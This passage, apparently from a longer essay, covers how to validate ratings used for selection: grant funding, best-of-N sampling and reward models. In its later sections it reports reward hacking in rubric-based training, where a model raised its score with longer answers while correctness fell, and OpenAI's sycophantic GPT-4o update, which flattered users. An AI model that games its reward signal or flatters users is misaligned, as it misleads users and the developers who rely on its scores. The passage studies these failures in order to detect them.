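| RewardBench2, 300 prompts | 4 | 0.63 | 86.7% |

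The main test's correlation of 0.27 is well above the threshold for 25% recovery, yet recovery was only 21%. The last two tests had almost the same correlation but very different recoveries. Recovery would equal the correlation if Brogden's two conditions held, but ties and the irregular spread of answer quality violate them. In one of Landesberg's simulations, limiting the judge to five scores instead of a continuous scale cut recovery from 57.6% to 40.8%, even though the noise in its judgement stayed the same.

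A recovery threshold also doesn't account for the resources needed to produce extra answers or for how much the answers differ in quality. Recovering 21% may be well worthwhile if extra answers take almost no resources and the best is much better than the average, while even 75% may not be if all the answers are about equally good. A developer should measure recovery on its own candidates and then apply the rule for graded value.

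### Acting on an uncertain estimate

If 12 of the 50 grants succeed, the funder's estimate of precision is 24%, which is above the required 20%. But the 95% interval starts near 14%. The funder could act on the estimate, on the lower limit, or on a figure that also reflects earlier experience.

A funder that makes many such decisions and can afford some losses should act on its best estimate of precision, however wide the interval. Turning down a profitable round costs it as much as funding an equally unprofitable one. Acting on the interval's lower limit treats a lack of evidence as evidence of failure. With 50 outcomes, the lower limit would exceed 20% only if at least 16 grants succeeded, which would happen only about 14% of the time for a rating with a true precision of 24.4%. Using the lower limit makes sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse, or when the people reporting the result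 stand to gain from it.

The observed 24% isn't necessarily the best estimate, though. If similar ratings have usually done worse, part of this result is probably luck. A Bayesian estimate allows for this by averaging the new result with a prior, which is what the funder expected before the test:

shrunk precision = (prior weight × prior precision + successes) / (prior weight + outcomes)

The prior weight is the number of outcomes that earlier experience counts as. Suppose similar ratings have averaged 15% precision, and the funder gives that experience a prior weight of 30. The shrunk precision is (30 × 0.15 + 12) / 80, or 20.6%. The funder should go ahead, but the chance that the true precision exceeds 20% is only slightly better than even. With a prior weight of 50, the shrunk precision would be 19.5% and the funder should hold back.

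With only 50 outcomes, the decision can depend on the prior, so the funder should write the prior down before the test and explain where it came from. It could come from earlier rounds or from the overall correlation. If 200 random outcomes put that correlation between 0.39 and 0.60, and the same relation held at the top, precision would be between about 18% and 31%. That range is as informative as about 170 outcomes from the top. But the funder is testing for a fault confined to the top, so it should give this prior far less weight than that. If the funder chose the rating as the best of several it tried, it should shrink the result further.

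### Whether more outcomes are worth buying

More outcomes would make the decision less dependent on the prior. The number needed to establish that a precision p₁ exceeds a break-even p₀ is

N = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. With p₀ at 20% and p₁ at 24.4%, N is about 540, all from top-rated proposals. At 50 grants a year, collecting them would take almost 11 years. If the true precision were 24.0%, N would be about 650.

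The funder doesn't need that much certainty to make a good decision. Another outcome is worth collecting only if it might change the funder's decision, and if that possible change is worth more than the cost of collecting it. If a success were worth 20 grants, the funder would need a precision of only 5%. The interval is already well above that, so further outcomes would be very unlikely to change the decision to fund.

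If the break-even precision is 20%, new outcomes could easily change the decision to run the round. Each percentage point of precision above or below 20% is worth £250,000 over 50 grants. Suppose the funder has past grants whose results nobody has assessed, and each assessment costs £2,000. Starting from the shrunk estimate of 20.6%, the funder can work out how far new outcomes are likely to move the estimate, and how much it would save by cancelling the round whenever the estimate fell below 20%. Knowing the precision exactly would be worth about £370,000 for the next round.

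| Further outcomes | Worth to the next round | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | £210,000 | £100,000 |
| 100 | £260,000 | £200,000 |
| 200 | £310,000 | £400,000 |
| 540 | £340,000 | £1,080,000 |

The first 50 outcomes provide more than half the value of perfect knowledge, and buying many more would cost more than it saved. If the funder expected to use the answer for five rounds, each outcome would be worth five times as much, and the best number to buy would rise to between 150 and 200. Even then, buying all 540 would leave the funder worse off than stopping at that number.

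### Giving the rating part of the decision

So far we have considered only using the rating fully or not using it at all. A funder can also use it only for the decisions where it works well.

The simplest way to use the rating is to remove weak proposals. Dropping the lower-rated half loses few of the most valuable ones. But if the funder then draws lots among the remaining 500, the selection gain is only 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for funding in rated order. Filtering works best when a fuller review follows, or when tests have shown that the rating can't order the remaining proposals.

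In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) propose a version of this, a "modified lottery", for NIH. Reviewers would identify the worthwhile proposals, and a computer would draw the winners from these. If NIH could fund 10% of applications, the draw might include the top 20% to 30%. Each applicant could enter one application per draw, and those who lost could enter again four months later. Reviewers would write critiques only for the proposals they rejected, and would no longer have to meet to argue over rankings.

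Fang and Casadevall call the present grant system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". Those benefits would include less bias, lower costs and a fairer chance for new researchers. Fang and Casadevall also compare choosing grants to picking shares, since professional investors seldom beat the market average for long. The comparison is weak because share prices already reflect most of what investors know. A promising proposal costs a funder no more than a poor one, so even slightly informative ratings have some value.

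A lottery among the top 20% would also give up the roughly one-sixth gain in citations that NIH could get by funding only the better-scored half. It would save NIH some of the cost of review, but when Fang and Casadevall wrote, the review centre's budget was $110 million, about 0.4% of NIH's total of roughly $30 billion. The cost argument is stronger if it includes the time applicants spend rewriting proposals, but the main argument for the lottery is fairness.

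A draw removes only part of the bias, because biased ratings still decide who enters. In the earlier case where panels overrated half of the proposals, drawing the 50 winners from the top 200 would reduce that half's grants only from 45 to about 41.

The British Academy gives the draw a much larger role in its small research grants. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality standard, and the roughly 60% that do all enter the draw. Applications have risen from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 since the draw began. The rise may have other causes, but if a lottery attracts more applicants, each has a lower chance of winning and more people spend time on proposals that fail.

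A narrower draw keeps most of the selection gain. The funder could award grants to the clear winners and draw lots only among proposals too close to separate:

| How the 50 grants are awarded | Selection gain |
|---|---|
| All in rated order | 1.03 |
| Top 40, then 10 drawn from the next 20 | 1.03 |
| Top 25, then 25 drawn from the next 75 | 0.97 |
| All 50 drawn from the top 200 | 0.70 |

The funder could find the proposals it can't separate by recalculating the ranking many times with different samples of reviewers. Proposals that win every time are clear winners, and those that win only sometimes go into the draw. Fang and Casadevall cite an Australian study of this kind, which concluded that 59% of funded grants could have missed out because of random variation in scoring. This method measures whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right, so if ratings turn out not to predict outcomes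 across a wider range of proposals, the draw should cover that range.

A draw supplies outcomes for candidates below the usual cut-off and also creates a fair comparison between winners and losers. HERC, a health economics research centre at Oxford, used a New Zealand funder's lottery to test whether winning a grant leads researchers to produce more. The results were inconclusive, but the study showed that such a trial is possible.

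#### Referring doubtful cases and adding other signals

Another approach is to let the rating settle clear cases and send doubtful ones for a closer look. One agent that Lee and colleagues tested compares programs in pairs and drops the loser only if the selector gives the winner at least a 70% chance of being better. The selector reached that threshold on 72% of the test pairs, and 87% of those choices were right. With a 90% threshold, it decided only 38% of the pairs but got 95% of those right. This approach is safe only because the selector's probabilities roughly matched how often it was right.

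Some measures of a judge's doubt are little use for deciding where to use a better judge. Landesberg tried to identify the quarter of prompts where a better judge would help most. Picking those where the first judge's two highest scores were closest achieved only 5% of the improvement over random picking that an ideal choice would have brought, because the top scores nearly always tied. Asking the judge to give a range with each score, and picking the prompts with the widest ranges, achieved 26%.

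The funder can combine the rating with other signals that predict later value, and the benefit depends on how much those signals overlap with the rating. Suppose an applicant's track record has a correlation of 0.3 with later value. If track record is uncorrelated with the rating, the combined correlation is 0.58 and the selection gain rises from 1.03 to 1.20. If the two have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the gain rises only to 1.08.

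The funder can use regression to find the weights on the rating and other signals that best predict later value. It should fit the regression to proposals near the cut-off, because weights from the whole pool may reflect the easy task of spotting weak proposals. With few outcomes the weights will be imprecise, especially the rating's, because the winners' ratings are so close together. Among the 50 winners, the standard error of the rating's weight is about 0.33, compared with about 0.13 for a signal that wasn't used to choose them. Including outcomes from the next 100 proposals lowers the rating's standard error to about 0.2. The funder should still use only two or three signals and check the combination on a later round.

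Finally, the funder can cap the share of the budget that the rating controls. It might award 40 grants in rated order and draw the other ten from the rest of the top half. This lowers the selection gain from 1.03 to 0.93 if the rating is sound, but limits the damage if it has an undiscovered fault at the top. The outcomes of the ten drawn grants would also help reveal such a fault, so the cap makes most sense for a new rating. The funder can raise it as evidence accumulates.

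| What the evidence shows | Allocation weight | Selection gain in the grant example, if the rating is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The lower limit is above break-even and the order holds near the cut-off | Full: fund in rated order | 1.03 |
| The best estimate is above break-even but the interval includes it | Full if the funder can afford a loss; buy outcomes while they could change the decision | 1.03 |
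| Good proposals stand out, but the rating can't order those near the cut-off | Fund the clear winners and draw lots for the rest | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| Another signal also predicts later value near the cut-off | Combine the two by regression | 1.08 to 1.20 |
| Nobody has tested the rating at the top | Cap its share of the budget | 0.93 with a cap of 80% |
| The rating identifies only weak proposals | Filter, then use a fuller review or a draw | 0.40 with a draw from the top half |
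| The best estimate is below break-even at every cut-off | None: choose another way or spend the money elsewhere | 0 with a lottery |

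## Keeping the test valid when selection gets stronger

Suppose applications to the grant scheme rise from 1,000 to 50,000 while the funder still has 50 grants, so the selection fraction drops from 5% to 0.1%. If the relation between rating and later value stays the same in the top 0.1%, the selection gain rises from 1.03 to about 1.68 standard deviations. But the funder has hardly any evidence that the relation holds there, because only one of the 50 grants in each earlier round went to a proposal in the top 0.1%. If those few proposals had been no better than average, the measured gain would have been 1.00 instead of 1.03, a difference nobody would have noticed. At the new selection fraction, the same fault would cut the gain from 1.68 to zero.

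AI developers face this problem when they use best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a limit on how much a fault at the top can matter. If the fault affects only the top share δ of scores, it can change the average value of the chosen answer by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^N

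of the distance between the worst and best possible values. For a fault in the top 0.1%, that is 0.4% with four answers, 6% with 64 and 63% with 1,000. A developer who tested the scores with four answers per prompt has therefore learned almost nothing about the top 0.1%. Gui and colleagues advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

A rating can help under mild selection and do harm under strict selection even if its errors are normally distributed. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one. The average scores of right and wrong answers mostly determine which one wins when there are few candidates. With many candidates, the spread of scores matters more, because the group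 with more variable scores produces more extreme ones.

Suppose half of all candidates are good. Their ratings average one point higher than those of the bad candidates, but the standard deviation is 1 for good candidates and 1.5 for bad ones.

| Selection fraction | Share of chosen candidates who are good |
|---|---|
| 30% | 66% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 17% |

In a test that selects the top 5%, the rating would do somewhat better than a lottery, but at 0.1% it would do much worse. Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for the number of candidates at which the top wrong answers score as high as the top right ones, the exponential of (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²). It gives about seven here, but would give about 3,000 if the bad candidates' standard deviation were 1.25, so a small difference in spread could go undetected through years of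 testing.

This kind of failure seems uncommon, at least over the range that researchers have tested. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and scoring model, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of them, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved writing computer code. With one scoring model, accuracy was highest when selecting from two candidates and about six percentage points lower when selecting from 32. Ordinary pairwise accuracy was almost as good as a statistic computed only from the top-scoring answers at predicting where limiting the number of candidates would help. The study still supports checking the scores' validity among the top-scoring answers before selecting more strictly.

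### Using the rating changes the pool

Stricter selection also gives applicants more reason to learn what earns a high score. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give the example of borrowers who change the details a lender scores without becoming any more likely to repay. Suppose a quarter of grant applicants learn to write proposals that panels rate one standard deviation higher, although the research is no better. These applicants would win about 36 of the 50 grants, and the selection gain would fall from 1.03 to 0.91. A test on last year's applicants would not show this, because they had not yet learned to write such proposals.

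In language-model training, the rating helps produce the candidates as well as choose among them. The rating comes from a reward model, a program (often itself a language model) that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The developer repeatedly adjusts the language model being trained to make it more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Why errors among the best answers dominate training

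Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a known result. If the developer maximises the reward score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal outcome is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the answer's score and β sets the size of the penalty. A smaller β means stronger training. With scores from 0 to 1 and β at 0.1, training raises the probability of an answer scored 1.0 about 150 times as much as that of an answer scored 0.5. Errors in scoring poor answers then hardly matter, because the trained model almost never gives answers with low scores. Errors among the top-scored answers affect most of what it produces.

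Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this precise under three assumptions. The score is a fixed function f of an answer's true quality, the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the scores are spread evenly over the same range. The distance that training moves the model then depends only on β, and

average true quality after training = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

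where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer scored u. In words, it is a weighted average of true quality, with weights that rise exponentially with the score. The table applies the formula to three reward models. The original model's average is 0.50.

| β | Weight on the top-scored 10% | All answers in the right order | Only the best 10% in the right order, the rest reversed | Best half reversed, the rest in the right order |
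|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

A reward model that ranks only the best 10% correctly is useless when training is weak, but it comes close to the optimum as training gets stronger. Zhang and colleagues report that this happens at moderate training pressure. If a reward model instead ranks the best half in reverse order, quality rises at first and then falls back towards 0.50. A developer who tested this second model with weak training would find nothing wrong.

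The even spread is a mild assumption, since quality can be measured by rank. The fixed function is a stronger assumption, because it means equally good answers always get equal scores. In the grant example, proposals with the same later value often have quite different ratings. Assuming a fixed function can also make faults at the top look milder than they are. If the order is wrong only within the best 10%, average quality never falls below 0.90 under strong training, because the answers that training favours are still better than 90% of the original model's answers. A few terrible answers with top scores would lower average quality far more.

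Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer to a given prompt. One language model wrote the rubrics, and another checked which criteria each answer met. An answer's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. To improve a rubric, the researchers showed the first model two excellent answers and asked it to add criteria that told them apart. They repeated this with several pairs of answers from a varied set of strong models, then used the rubrics to train a small model. Its win rate is the share of comparisons it won against a stronger version of itself.

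| Training method | General prompts, win rate | Health prompts, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| Rubrics refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Rubrics refined on one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Rubrics refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 34.4% |
| Imitating excellent answers, without a rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% |

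In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held up much longer. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which removed differences of taste between the two roles but left open whether people would agree with its judgments. Scores on a separate health test with criteria from experts also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

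Even the refined rubrics were weak at comparing high-quality answers. They agreed with the judge on 47.9% of pairs of high-quality answers, up from 40.3%, and on 69.8% of pairs of lower-quality ones, up from 66.2%. The researchers counted ties as errors, so these figures can fall below 50%. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from range narrowing, if the better answers differed less in quality.

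### When the right order is not enough

For best-of-N selection, a reward model that puts every pair of answers in the right order is always optimal, because the top-scored answer is the best one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a reward model isn't always optimal for training, which also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If the answers that the model being trained usually gives all score nearly the same, the scores provide little indication of how to change it. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of the scores shrinks.

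They showed this by squeezing together the scores of the reward model that defined true quality in their experiment, without changing their order. Training on the squeezed scores improved true quality less than the same amount of training on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly. But in longer training, improvement under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Accuracy therefore protects against harm, but it doesn't determine how fast a model improves.

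Earlier evidence from human votes also supports accuracy as a measure. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Pairwise accuracy predicted the votes better than the other measures they compared. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompt tended to predict the votes better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because training exploits whatever the reward model judges badly. Nine reward models are a small sample, but the finding is a reason to test a rating separately on each important group of candidates.

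### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions using rubrics and a fairly accurate checking model. Three stronger models then judged its answers against those of the same model before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't.

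On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model could raise its score by writing longer answers that covered more points. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, the judges were AI systems that may have biases, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once.

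When the researchers used a weaker checking model, the rating got worse as training went on. At each stage, they took the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three judges rejected. In the medical runs, that share rose from 39% to 65%, so a test at the start of training would have overstated how reliable the checker was by the end. With the more accurate checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

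OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Among several changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change might have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting it. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it didn't identify the ratings as the sole cause or measure their share of the effect.

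Before its release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training. Such a trial can show that users approve of a model's answers, but it is weak evidence that the answers are good for them.

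### Outcomes for candidates the rating would reject

The funder can't tell from its own records whether the rating has begun to reject good proposals, because rejected proposals have no outcomes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Updating the rating on such data can make it worse, even if the applicants never change. Valdrighi and colleagues construct an example that amounts to a lender with two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender accepts only one kind, which makes up a tenth of applicants. Refitting its simple model to the loans it has made lowers the other kind's score as far as the model's settings allow. Nothing in the data contradicts the lower score, because the lender has no repayment data on the people it turned down.

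The funder can avoid this problem by making some random awards below the funding line in every round. Suppose it gives 45 grants in rated order and draws the other five at random from the remaining 955 proposals. The selection gain falls from 1.03 to about 0.94, but the funder can now compare the two groups. The top-rated winners should outperform the randomly chosen ones by about 1.10 standard deviations. After one round, the 95% interval around that difference is roughly ±0.9, which is too wide to be much use. After five rounds, it is about ±0.4. If the funder draws more heavily from some rating bands than others, it needs the sampling weights described earlier.

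Without random awards, the funder has to guess the missing outcomes from those of similar candidates who were successful. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) did this with job applications to a large American company, comparing recruiters with two computer models. A standard model chose the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed, while an exploratory model also favoured applicants whose chances were uncertain, so that it could learn from the results. The paper estimated that the company would hire 32% of the standard model's choices, 27% of the exploratory model's and 10% of the recruiters'.

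These estimates assume that interviewed and uninterviewed applicants with similar CVs would have done equally well. This is plausible because recruiters saw little beyond the CV, and a check using the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient recruiters supported it. The estimates are also limited because the outcome was whether applicants were hired, not how well they did the job. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among similar candidates, and that every kind of candidate has some chance of selection. A random draw guarantees both conditions for the candidates it covers.

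### When to retest and when to lower the weight

Random awards from the whole pool don't help much with testing stricter selection, because almost none of them go to proposals in the extreme top. The funder needs past outcomes from the new, narrower group. Four rounds of 50 grants include 100 outcomes from the top 2.5% of proposals but only four from the top 0.1%, so the funder can check the new top group against its records if it halves the selection fraction, but not if it goes straight to 0.1%. Tightening in steps gives it time to collect outcomes from each narrower group.

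| Change | What to test | What to do until outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Lower selection fraction | Selection gain and order inside the new top group | Reduce the fraction by no more than half at a time |
| New kinds of applicant or new help with writing | Outcomes of old and new kinds of proposal at the same rating | Cap the rating's share of the budget |
| New panel, scoring form or AI judge | Old and new ratings of the same proposals | Use the old rating for part of the budget |
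| No known change | The top-rated winners' lead over the randomly drawn ones, in every round | Keep the present weight |

In language-model training, the pool of answers changes continuously, so developers need to test the reward model on answers from the current version of the language model. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models correctly ranked 76% of pairs of answers from other models, but only 59% of pairs from the model they were about to train. A good result on a public benchmark would not have revealed this gap.

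The funder should also decide in advance what result will lower the rating's weight. It might cut the rating's share of the budget from 90% to 50% if the top-rated winners outperform the randomly chosen ones by an average of less than 0.6 standard deviations over the last three rounds. With five random awards a round, a sound rating would fail this check about 3% of the time, and a useless one about 99% of the time. A rating that had lost half its predictive power would fail only about 57% of the time, so the funder would need more random awards or more rounds to reliably detect a partial decline. If it repeats the check every year, it should expect an occasional false alarm.

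A rule is most useful when the evidence conflicts, as it did before OpenAI's April 2025 update. The company has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

In the grant example, later value takes two years to appear, so the funder will have run further rounds before the outcomes can reveal a problem. It can get an earlier warning by asking independent assessors, who haven't seen the ratings or the scoring guide, to compare some top-rated proposals with lower-rated ones. The same kind of comparison exposed the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. If the assessors no longer prefer the top-rated proposals, the funder has good reason to wait for the outcomes before making selection stricter, even though the rating may not be at fault.
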